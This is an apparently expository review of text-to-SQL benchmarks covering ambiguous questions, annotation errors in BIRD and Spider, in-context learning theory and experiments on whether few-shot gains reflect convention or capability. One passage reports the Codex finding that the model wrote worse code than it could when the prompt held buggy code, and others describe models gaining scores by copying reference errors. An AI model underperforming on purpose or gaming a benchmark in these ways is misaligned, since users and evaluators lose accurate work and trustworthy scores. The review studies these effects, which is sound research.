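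Recent work still finds a wide gap between how often queries return the reference result and how often they match the reference text. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 550 questions about business databases. Of the queries that ran, between 57% and 80% returned the reference result, depending on the complexity of the database. Fewer than 7% matched the reference text, even though the comparison ignored capital letters, spacing, aliases and the order of columns.

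### When both readings are correct

Measuring how much of a model's score depends on guessing the authors' reading requires questions that differ only in the choice being tested. Xu and colleagues built such a test, called SpecBridge. One of its requests is for "the average rental price per day" of the films in each rating category. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The request doesn't specify whether to average the two daily prices, which gives $2.00, or to divide the average price by the average number of days, which gives $1.50.

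Each test in SpecBridge has three requests. One leaves open which of two readings is meant, and the other two each ask for one of those readings in otherwise identical wording. If a model gets a specific request wrong, it could not compute that reading. If it gets both specific requests right but gives only one answer to the open request, it could have computed the missing reading but did not report it.

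Xu and colleagues based the choices on real benchmark failures. They looked for BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong as worded but got right when given an exact description of the reference query. They then built similar choices into new queries on 12 existing databases. Two authors removed the doubtful cases, which left 204 tests for the analysis.

Xu and colleagues gave these tests to two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. They prompted the models to state any important assumption and to add SQL for any other reading the request supported. The models could usually compute a reading when a request specified it. Even so, in the tests where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet gave both readings for the open request only 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

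Ties were among the hardest choices to notice. In the 22 tests about ties, no model returned both readings more than once. Ties are easy to miss because the choice lies in a `LIMIT` clause, which isn't mentioned in the request. When a model missed a reading of any kind, it could compute it when asked in 72% to 94% of cases.

A benchmark with one reference query per question cannot measure any of this. A model gets the point if it follows the reference query's interpretation, whether or not it detected the ambiguity. That interpretation also varies between datasets. For example, the reference queries for Spider's own questions handle ties differently from those for the questions it imported from GeoQuery.

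Counting follows the same pattern. When a question asks for a count over joined tables, most of BIRD's reference queries count the joined rows. In Spider's imported questions about academic publications, films and restaurant reviews, the reference queries never do so in the 39 cases where either method was possible. The same wording can therefore require different answers on BIRD and this part of Spider.

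The mixture matters for anyone who draws examples from Spider at random. Gao and colleagues drew theirs from a training set of 8,659 questions, of which *SyntaxSQLNet* lists 1,659 as imported from six older datasets. Nearly one example in five may therefore come from people with different habits from those who wrote the test questions. Xu and colleagues found that each group keeps to its convention in both training and development data, so a model can pick up the convention from examples. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change only the convention.

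To measure the effect on scores, Xu and colleagues applied the other reading to BIRD's reference queries wherever it made sense. This changed the answers to 156 of the 664 development questions that left a choice open. They then asked the four models 137 questions that depended on ties, counting or the type of join. Two of the researchers confirmed that both readings were valid for 79 of these questions.

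On those 79 questions, the models' answers matched BIRD's reference 25% of the time. When either reading counted as correct, accuracy rose to 57%. Of the 236 answers that did not match the reference, 99 were right under the other reading. The remaining 137 matched neither reading, so they contained other mistakes or returned the result in a different form.

The increase is large because the researchers selected questions where the choice changes the answer. Spread over all 1,534 development questions and four models, those 99 answers amount to about 1.6 points per model. That still matters, because Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) report in *SALUS* that only one to three points separate the top systems on BIRD's leaderboard.

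These 99 answers also show where few-shot examples could raise a model's score without improving its SQL. On the questions about ties and counting, 90 answers followed the reading that BIRD rejects and 37 followed the one it accepts. A few examples from BIRD's training set might reverse that preference. On the tests that Xu and colleagues wrote, however, the models already took the conventional reading in 76% to 91% of the cases where they took one of the two readings, so they don't seem to have a fixed habit that examples would always correct.

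Open choices of this kind are also only one reason why a model fails a question as worded but succeeds with an exact description. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted such failures by cause and attributed most of them to other causes, including wrong output columns, a phrase that the tested model linked to a different column, and requirements that the question left out. Some of these other causes are conventions too, such as returning a name when the reference returns an ID. GPT-6 Sol sorted the same failures and agreed with Opus on only 53% of them, attributing 35 to open choices compared with 16 for Opus.

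### Conventions and plain errors

For 17 BIRD questions, all four models took the reading that the benchmark rejects. One of these asks how many people with a normal level of a liver enzyme are male. The reference query returns 1,924, the number of laboratory records, while the models counted 45 patients. Xu and colleagues treat both as possible readings, though many people would call the reference query a mistake.

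The difference affects how to judge a gain. If the reference query gives one reasonable answer out of several, a model that learns to agree with it has learned a convention that may be useful elsewhere. If the query does not answer the question at all, agreeing with it has no value outside the benchmark. SpotIt turned up a clear example of each. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and its reference contains this condition:

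```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The author evidently meant to exclude both `-` and `+-`, but SQL treats the text `'+-'` standing alone as false, so the second half of the condition has no effect and patients with the value `+-` stay in. No reading of the question supports this. Another BIRD question asks how many male patients had an examination in certain years and received a certain diagnosis. The reference query counts examinations, while a model's query counted patients. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept either answer, because a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. On BIRD's own database, the model's queries for both questions returned the same results as the reference queries, so neither the error nor the ambiguity affected the usual score.

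Several teams have recently estimated how many reference queries are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes an audit in which a language model flagged suspicious questions and human experts judged them. The audit covered BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand. They also built a program that compares each reference query with queries from four language models, and adjusted its totals for the mistakes it made on hand-checked samples. *GBV-SQL* (2025) and *MCI-SQL* (2026) each present a text-to-SQL system and an audit of the data used to test it.

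| Audit | Questions | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| *GBV-SQL* | Spider development set | About 24% (183 that its system failed, 62 that it passed) |
| Zhou and colleagues, estimate | Spider development set | 27% (95% interval 21–33%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | About 27% (412 questions) |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 random BIRD questions | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues, estimate | BIRD development set, November 2025 update | 37% (95% interval 30–43%) |
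| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 questions | 52.8% |
| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 questions | 62.8% |

Some audits count faulty questions, notes or data among these errors, as well as faulty SQL. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand. The figures from other audits of BIRD are much lower. Li and colleagues, for example, removed roughly 6% of the development questions.

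The estimates differ so much partly because the auditors disagree about what an error is. Zhou and colleagues assembled 166 confirmed errors in BIRD and classed 134 as incorrect SQL and 14 as ambiguous questions. In their example of incorrect SQL, the request is for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. The reference query uses `LIMIT 1`, so it returns one account although several qualify. The plural wording of the request supports their verdict. But in 71 of the 166 cases the correction involved `LIMIT` or `DISTINCT`, which determine how a query treats ties and whether it counts repeated rows. Xu and colleagues might class some of those cases as conventions.

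*Pervasive Annotation Errors* also combines the two in its headline figure. Of the 263 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, 78 were ambiguous or did not specify the output. The other 185, or 37% of the subset, had only other kinds of faults. In one of these, the note equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, by contrast, seven of the "errors" are undisclosed conventions. The reference queries delete quotation marks from the text they return, and the scorer rejects any answer that keeps them, but the questions don't include this rule. A model could hardly infer it from the question, but one example would reveal it.

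Neither audit reports how many cases are purely conventions and how many are purely mistakes. A substantial share of BIRD's reference queries are probably wrong under any sensible reading, and the highest published error rates probably include many defensible choices.

Errors can change which system looks best. *Pervasive Annotation Errors* took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems. The CHESS system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. Another system, GSR, improved slightly but fell from fourth to thirteenth. With only 100 questions, the exact rankings are uncertain, but changes this large are hard to explain by chance alone.

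Zhou and colleagues asked how large a lead one system must have over another to keep it after every faulty reference is corrected. With 37% of the queries in doubt, they concluded that a difference of less than 5.09 points on BIRD's development set is unreliable. They assumed the worst case, in which each correction helps one system and hurts the other, so smaller differences may often be real. But a gain of two or three points from adding examples is well below that threshold.

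A model can also earn points by repeating the benchmark authors' mistakes. In the retest on corrected questions, two of the original reference queries counted repeated rows because they lacked `DISTINCT`. CHESS included it, and the original benchmark marked both of its answers wrong. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, left it out and received credit for both answers until the correction. Pourreza and Rafiei saw the same thing on Spider, where they examined 102 questions that two systems had failed. They judged 81.6% of the answers from a system based on GPT-4 to be correct, compared with 67.3% of the reference queries. They judged only 25.5% of the answers from the other system, a fine-tuned T5 model, to be correct, and its errors with `LIMIT` followed the same pattern as those in the reference queries. They add that few-shot prompting offers only partial protection, because the examples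 come from the same training set.

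## Why models follow the conventions of their examples

Without examples in its prompt, Codex sorted to find the smallest state, even though it could already write a MAX subquery. It switched to a subquery when the prompt contained ten GeoQuery examples, one of which used a subquery. The most developed explanation for this kind of switch is that the model uses the examples as evidence about what sort of text it is continuing.

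### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a language model, trained to predict the next token of a document, predicts better if it can infer what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this kind of hidden pattern a concept. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the pattern will continue with "Polish", as GPT-3 does.

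The model need not commit to a single concept. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. For a choice between SQL conventions, a simplified version of the formula is:

```
P(answer | examples, question)
    = sum over all c of  P(c | examples) × P(answer | question, c)
```

Here c is a convention, such as finding the smallest value with a subquery. The first factor is the weight of that convention after the model has seen the examples, and the second is the probability of a particular answer if that convention applies. In this version, examples change only the first factor. In the general formula, the second factor can also depend on the whole prompt, so a model could learn from the examples how to do something.

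The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two conventions, the subquery and the sort, and that the subquery convention has a weight of 0.30 before any examples. Authors who favour subqueries use one for 75% of questions about a smallest value, and authors who favour sorting use one for 25%. An example with a subquery is then three times as likely under the first convention as under the second. By Bayes' rule, each such example multiplies the odds by three, so they rise from 0.43 (0.30 to 0.70) to 1.29, 3.86 and 11.57. As probabilities:

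| Examples with a subquery | Weight of the subquery convention | Probability that the next query uses a subquery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The last column is the sum in the formula. After one example, it is 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.53.

A small shift in probability can change which query a model writes. The sorting query and the subquery version both begin with `SELECT state_name FROM state`, and the next word is ORDER in the first and WHERE in the second. Rajkumar and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a model with these probabilities would always write the sorting query when given no examples and the subquery version when given one.

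An example that sorts divides the odds by three, so one example of each kind leaves the weight at 0.30. Equal numbers of opposite examples always cancel, and researchers can test this prediction by mixing the two kinds.

Examples make no difference when the question already determines the right answer. A request for every state whose population equals the smallest, for instance, has the same right answer under both conventions. The second factor is then equal for every c, and because the weights add up to 1, the sum does not depend on the examples. The second factor also limits how much examples can help. If a model gets this query right only 60% of the time even when the convention is certain, evidence about the convention cannot raise its accuracy above 60%.

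Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's most probable answer becomes the best one for the concept behind the prompt. The weight of each rival concept shrinks exponentially, as the weight of the sorting convention does here. Prompts can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which real biographies rarely do, and the proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these jumps obscure. It also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that the training text follows a simple statistical process, and that the concept behind the prompt occurred in training.

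To check the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Adding examples did not help when all the training text came from one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, or when the examples came from concepts missing from the training text. In this setting, examples only selected among concepts the model had learned in training. The experiment did not test whether a large model can learn an unfamiliar programming language from its prompt.

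### How well the account fits real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a two-concept version of this model to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They gave Llama up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a particular personality, then asked it yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. Their formula also covered the effect of changing Llama's internal activations directly. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

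Bigelow and colleagues had to make one change for the simple account to fit. They replaced the number of examples, N, with N raised to a power below 1, so that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If that power were one half, the weights in the invented case above would be 0.56, 0.67 and 0.74 after one, two and three examples, and would reach 0.79 after four examples instead of two. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and it describes individual answers less well.

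The order of examples is a bigger difficulty, because multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, but real models are sensitive to order. Even in the artificial setting of Xie and colleagues, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement of Bayesian learning. Suppose a model predicts the next item, adds a random draw from that prediction to the prompt, and predicts again. If the model is a Bayesian learner and the order of the data doesn't matter, the second prediction can differ from the first, but the differences must average to zero across possible draws. They found violations in three experiments, and uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not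 Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) responded in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that order effects measurably worsen predictions but do not refute the Bayesian account. A model's predictions can be close to Bayesian when averaged over many orderings, even if they are not for any single ordering. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues traced the order effects to the part of the model that encodes each token's position.

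The position of the examples in the prompt also affects a model's predictions. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same block of five examples between four places in the prompt. For a small Qwen model classifying news stories, this changed up to 45.5% of the predictions. Larger models were generally more stable, though not on every task. The inference account is therefore a good guide to which way examples push a model, but a poor guide to how many examples a real model will need.

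### Copying inside the model

The inference account describes a model's predictions without explaining how the model computes them. Part of the mechanism is copying. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have many attention heads that add information from earlier tokens to the computation at the current one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes induction heads as attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy forward information from the tokens right after them. If Y followed X earlier in the text, an induction head makes Y more likely after the next X.

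This could account for much of the alias pattern in Codex's GeoQuery queries. In the examples, the table name and `AS` come before aliases such as `STATEalias0`. When the new query reaches `AS`, an induction head could find the earlier uses of `AS` and make the alias that followed them more likely, without any information about what an alias is for. An alias for a table that no example uses, such as `LAKEalias0`, takes more than literal copying, because the model has to attach the ending `alias0` to a new table name. Copying also cannot account for Codex's use of MIN where its example had MAX.

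Yang and colleagues looked for separate attention heads behind task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning means using the examples to match an input to the right answer. They scored each head by how strongly its output pointed towards the possible answers as a group, and by how well it favoured the correct answer over the others. Then they removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama 3 8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt.

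When the top recognition heads were removed, the share of answers that came from the allowed set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the share of allowed answers fell by only about 10%. Recognition heads attended more to the answers in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the new question. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads.

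In another test, Yang and colleagues recorded the output of the recognition heads while the model processed prompts with examples, then inserted that output while the model answered without examples. Accuracy rose to about the level the model reached with examples. Without examples, the model evidently made mistakes on these datasets mainly because it lacked information about which answers were allowed, not because it could not distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

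It is only speculation that, in Codex, recognition heads supply the aliases and learning heads turn MAX into MIN. None of these datasets involves code, and an SQL query doesn't come from a short list of allowed answers. When Yang and colleagues had the model write short film reviews, inserting the output of the learning heads helped more than inserting that of the recognition heads. The relative importance of the two kinds of head may differ again for SQL.

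### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much a model learns from the pairing of questions and answers in its examples. Most of their experiments change the answers in the examples and leave everything else alone. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews and one example is "This film is great":

| Answers in the examples | Answer shown for "This film is great" | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the pairing |
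|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Does well | Does well |
| Random | positive or negative | Does well | Does badly |
| Flipped | negative | Gives the true answers | Gives reversed answers |
| Abstract | a symbol such as 1 | Can only guess | Does well |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct answers in few-shot examples with random ones. It tested six language models, each with two ways of making predictions, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Even examples with only wrong answers usually kept most of the benefit of correct ones.

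Other features of the examples mattered more. When the model predicted answers directly, replacing the real answer options with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than shuffling them did. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings. One model trained specifically to use examples kept 95% of the gain on classification when given random sentences paired with random answers from the right set, as long as the layout stayed the same. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts in a strict sense of learning, but did learn the expected form of the input and output in a broader sense.

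*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenges this conclusion, finding large differences between datasets that averages obscure. On one hate-speech dataset, a model's accuracy was about 80 points lower when all the example answers were wrong than when they were all correct. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of wrong answers, which implies a loss of about 31 points when every answer is wrong. The effects were smallest on tasks where the model barely beat random guessing even with correct examples. Wrong answers can therefore have little effect on accuracy either because the model already knows the task well or because it cannot do the task.

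In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues showed that both sides could be right, depending on the model. They tested models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets, using examples with correct answers, random answers or abstract answers such as arbitrary numbers. With random answers, even the smallest models scored above chance (the smallest GPT-3 by about 10 points), but accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more examples. With abstract answers, accuracy rose steeply with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct answers.

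A model that learns to write 1 for a positive review has picked up a pairing it had never seen, but it may do so by recognising the reviews as positive or negative and then attaching the new labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks like learning could be an advanced form of recognition. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that models with more competition between them make worse use of examples.

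Flipped answers are a harder test because the examples contradict what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per answer, flipped the answers in some or all of them, and scored the models against the true answers. With every example flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Smaller models largely ignored the flipped answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance.

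Wei and colleagues also tested Codex, though on text classification rather than programming. When they renamed the answers "foo" and "bar", two earlier Codex models scored close to chance on two of the harder datasets, while the later code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.

Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to reverse their answers when the labels in their examples were flipped. Google's PaLM dropped to as low as 31% accuracy with flipped examples, but no instruction-tuned version of it fell clearly below chance. Such training doesn't always prevent reversal, since text-davinci-002 reversed its answers despite having been trained to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks whose answers are arbitrary symbols restores the ability to follow flipped labels.

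Small models still have trouble following examples with flipped answers. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they followed the flipped answers about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

A coding convention should be much easier to change than the meaning of "positive". In the inference account, the hypothesis that the author writes "negative" for good reviews has a tiny starting weight. If that weight were 0.001 and each example tripled the odds, it would take seven examples to pass one half, compared with one for the subquery convention in the table above. Both ways of handling ties are consistent with what the model has learned about SQL, so a model that doesn't follow flipped answers may still adopt a tie convention readily. None of these studies tested this directly.

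### Format and discrimination

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from examples comes from putting answers in the expected form. For each of nine classification datasets, they gave five random examples to four models trained to follow instructions, including two versions of GPT-3.5, and compared every answer with the one the same model gave without examples.

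The gain from few-shot examples can be divided into three parts. Some answers became correct because the model stopped giving answers outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Others became correct because the model started using wording that the scoring program could recognise, such as "not entailment" instead of "no-entailment". The third part, discrimination, counts only answers that were in an acceptable form both with and without the examples. It is the number that changed from wrong to right, minus the number that changed from right to wrong, as a share of all questions.

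The first two parts were positive for every model and dataset and made up much of the total gain. Discrimination was unreliable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Examples corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of correct answers wrong. Tasks that compare two sentences were a partial exception, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's discrimination improved there about as much as its form.

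When Long and colleagues listed the allowed answers in the instructions instead of giving examples, most of the models did about as well as they had with examples. Adding examples to those instructions helped little. Wrong answers in the examples reduced discrimination but left the improvement in form almost intact. This helps explain why Min and colleagues saw such small losses from random answers, because the examples still showed the models what an answer should look like.

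Examples that closely resembled the new question did improve discrimination. The models tended to repeat these examples' answers, which were often right for the new question too. Similar examples also helped more than random ones in Gao and colleagues' tests on Spider.

The closest parallel to coding style comes from summarisation, where Long and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference. On a set of chat conversations, ordinary examples raised one GPT-3.5 model's score from 26.4 to 32.3. When they reworded the example summaries in a more formal style without changing the meaning, the score was only 27.6, so most of the gain had come from matching the style of the reference summaries. In text-to-SQL, the exact-set match metric can reward the same kind of imitation.

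Form and discrimination are harder to separate in SQL than in classification, because a convention that looks like a matter of form can change a query's result. A model could pick up a convention by recognising a familiar way of writing SQL or by learning a new rule from the examples, and the score would be the same either way.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Recent models still depend on features of the examples besides their correctness. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models, from Llama 2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. For sentiment classification, they reversed the sentiment of some of the 32 examples in the prompt, often by adding a negation, and updated the answers to match. The edited examples were still correct, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful" with the answer "negative". Each prompt also included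 instructions to do sentiment analysis and write only "positive" or "negative".

Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families and sizes as the share of edited examples grew, sometimes below the accuracy with no examples. Qiu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on logic puzzles and arithmetic problems when they added irrelevant facts or numbers to the examples without changing the answers. The effect was strongest for small models and hard tasks.

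Their explanation sums over hypotheses, as the inference account does, but each hypothesis covers more than the task. It can include what kind of input to expect, which features matter and what form the solution takes. If many examples reverse the meaning of a positive word, the model may become more inclined to reverse it even in a review that gives no reason to. Similarly, an example SQL query can answer its own question correctly and still push the model towards the wrong convention for handling ties in the next question.

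It is less clear how much examples still help reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. If a model already follows written instructions well, examples do less to improve the form of its answers, as Long and colleagues found with much older models. Examples can still help with choices that the instructions don't mention, including most benchmark conventions. Qiu and colleagues show that examples can change overall accuracy on problems that take several steps, but the change could come from the reasoning or from the format of the answer. To distinguish the two in reasoning models, researchers would need to apply an analysis like that of Long and colleagues to problems that take many steps.

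### When the code in the prompt has bugs

Models can also follow the mistakes in their examples. OpenAI's 2021 paper introducing Codex reported that when the prompt contained subtly buggy code, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing. Telling it to write correct code did not close the gap, and the gap was wider for larger models. The paper described this as a form of misalignment, meaning that the model could do what its user wanted but did something else.

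The inference account can explain this result. Codex learned to predict code on GitHub, where a file that begins with careless code probably continues with more of it, so a bug in the prompt is evidence that more will follow. Bugs in the prompt would affect larger models more if those models are better at detecting subtle evidence, which fits their greater tendency to follow flipped answers. The account also helps explain why Min and colleagues saw only small losses from random answers. A wrong "positive" or "negative" still shows the right set of answers, so the model can choose between them using what it has already learned about the task, whereas buggy code shows a whole way of writing that the model can reproduce.

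When the examples in a prompt contain bugs, a low score understates the model's capability, because the same model can write better code after a clean prompt. But if a benchmark's reference queries have the same faults as the examples, such as a missing DISTINCT, copying those faults can raise the score.

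## How to test whether a gain comes from convention or capability

If few-shot examples help by letting the model infer which convention to use, examples with opposite conventions should cancel out, and the examples' convention should make no difference when the question already specifies one. There is no reason to expect a gain in capability to follow this pattern. Researchers can therefore test a few-shot gain by changing the convention in the examples, and then by regrading the answers under a rule that accepts either convention.

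### Mark the open choices

The first step is to sort the test questions by whether they leave a choice open. Xu and colleagues count a question as open if no word in it or in its notes settles the choice. For example, "all" settles what to do about ties, and "distinct" settles how to count. This rule is quick and repeatable, but people need to check the results. Meaning can settle a choice without any keyword, as it did for the molecules with double-bonded oxygen.

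Each open question then needs a second reference query that differs only in following the other reading. If both queries return the same result on the database, that result can't be used to tell which reading a model took. Li and colleagues started with 189 pairs of BIRD questions whose queries followed opposite conventions. They dropped 105 pairs because the wording, such as "as a percentage" or "list all tied rows", settled the choice.

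Ties and counts are easy to look for, but other choices are common too. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) sorts 44 ambiguous BIRD questions by the cause of the ambiguity. In 20, the form of the output was unclear, such as whether a lap time should be in milliseconds or in minutes and seconds. In nine, a phrase could refer to more than one column or value, such as "Fresno schools", which could mean schools in the city or the county.

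Examples can clarify only some of what a question leaves unstated. *ARCS* distinguishes conventions that apply across a whole dataset, such as how to treat ties or round numbers, from ambiguities in a single question. An example about superheroes can show how a benchmark handles ties throughout, but not whether "Fresno" in another question means the city or the county.

It is best to do this marking before looking at any model's answers, because seeing a favoured model get a question "wrong" makes it tempting to call the choice open. Questions that leave no choices open should stay in the test as a comparison group.

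### Change only the convention

The next step is to run the same questions with four prompts:

- **None:** no examples.
- **Matched:** examples that follow the same convention as the question's reference query.
- **Opposite:** examples that follow the other convention.
- **Mixed:** about equal numbers of each.

Examples convey more than the convention; they also show, for instance, that the answer should be a bare query with no explanation. Comparing matched examples with mixed ones controls for this, because both prompts contain the same number of solved questions in the same layout.

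Mixed and opposite examples also create different kinds of conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes examples that contradict each other from prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Mixed examples create the first kind of conflict. Opposite examples agree with each other but may contradict what the model would have done without them.

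Li and colleagues ran this experiment with real BIRD questions. BIRD's query for "How many users obtained the Announcer badge?" counts badge records, while its query for "How many users were awarded the Citizen Patrol badge?" counts distinct users. The two methods can give different answers because a user can earn the same badge more than once.

The test used the 84 pairs left after filtering. The queries differed over counting in 53 pairs, over ties in 16, and over something else in 15. Language models had judged both queries in each pair defensible. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 120 questions from these pairs, with about 17 examples in each prompt, all from different databases. No prompt included the other half of the question's own pair. Gemini also answered 151 "outside" questions, which asked for counts but belonged to none of the pairs, with 14 counting examples in the prompt.

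| Examples in the prompt | Paired questions (120) | Outside questions (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| Mixed | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| None | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Opposite | 53.3% | 40.4% |

On the paired questions, matched examples beat opposite ones by 13.3 points. Of the 20 answers that changed between right and wrong, 18 changed in the predicted direction. On the outside questions, the gap was 29.8 points, with 47 changes in the predicted direction and two against it. Convention affected the score even when the examples came from unrelated databases.

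The mixed prompt scored 2.5 points above the prompt without examples on one set and 3.3 points below it on the other, roughly as expected if the examples' effects cancelled out. If solved questions had made Gemini much better at SQL in general, the mixed prompt should have scored higher on both sets, although noise could hide a small improvement.

A weakness of the design is that switching from matched to opposite examples changes some of the wording as well as the convention, because the two halves of a pair are different questions. A stricter version would keep the example questions the same and rewrite only their queries.

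### Why opposite examples cost more than matched ones gain

On the outside questions, matched examples raised the score by 4.0 points over no examples, while opposite examples lowered it by 25.8. This is probably because Gemini already followed the interpretation in the reference query on most of the questions it could answer, so matched examples could correct few answers while opposite examples could make many wrong.

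The paired questions show the same thing more clearly. Li and colleagues had written rules that prefer one side of each choice, such as counting distinct items or returning a single row in a tie. Half of the reference queries followed the preferred side and half followed the other. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers were:

| Reference query follows | None | Matched | Mixed | Opposite |
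|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred side (60 questions) | 41 | 42 | 40 | 36 |
| The other side (60 questions) | 29 | 38 | 33 | 28 |

When the reference followed the preferred side, matched examples added one correct answer and opposite examples removed five. When it followed the other side, matched examples added nine and opposite examples removed one. Gemini evidently tended to follow the preferred side by default, and examples had the most effect when they showed the other side.

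On the outside questions, though, Gemini must have adapted its counting method to the question even without examples. The reference queries counted distinct items in 72 cases and rows in 79, and the wrong method always gave the wrong number. A model that always counted the same way could have got at most 79 of the 151 right, or 52%, but Gemini got 66% without examples. The wording or the tables may have contained hints, or BIRD may have been in its training data. Either way, a question with no deciding keyword can still favour one reading.

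How to interpret each comparison therefore depends on the model's default. The gap between matched and opposite examples measures how easily examples can steer the model, but it would badly overstate how much an ordinary few-shot prompt gains from convention. That gain was at most about four points on the outside questions. A team whose model already has good defaults may also lose more from badly chosen examples than it could gain from good ones.

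### Check questions whose wording settles the choice

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 470 BIRD questions, this time sorting them with a program instead of a language model. The program checked the form of each question's reference query for choices about counting, ties and whether to multiply ratios by 100.

Consistent examples beat mixed ones by 12.1 points when the question's wording left the choice open, with 26 answers changing from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The difference was only 0.8 points, well within chance, when the wording fixed the choice. This is strong evidence that the examples worked by settling which convention to use.

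Both prompts in this comparison contained examples, however, so it can't show whether either kind of example was better than none. Comparing results with and without examples on the fixed questions alone would also help in judging a few-shot gain. A gain there can't come from the convention that the wording already settles, but it could still come from another convention, such as which columns to return.

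### Add conflicting examples step by step

If a gain comes from convention, it should shrink gradually as more of the examples conflict with the reference queries. To test this, Li and colleagues built 75 pairs of entries that made the same request but followed opposite conventions for counting or handling ties. One entry in each pair was a real benchmark question, and Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 wrote the other. The researchers started with a collection of only the entries that agreed with the test questions' reference queries, then added the conflicting entries in four steps until these made up half of the collection.

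Gemini and Claude each answered 246 real BIRD and Spider questions, with the eight most similar entries from the collection in the prompt:

| Conflicting share of the collection | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Claude-Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2% | 70.7% |
| 19% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| 33% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| 43% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| No examples | 57.3% | 49.2% |

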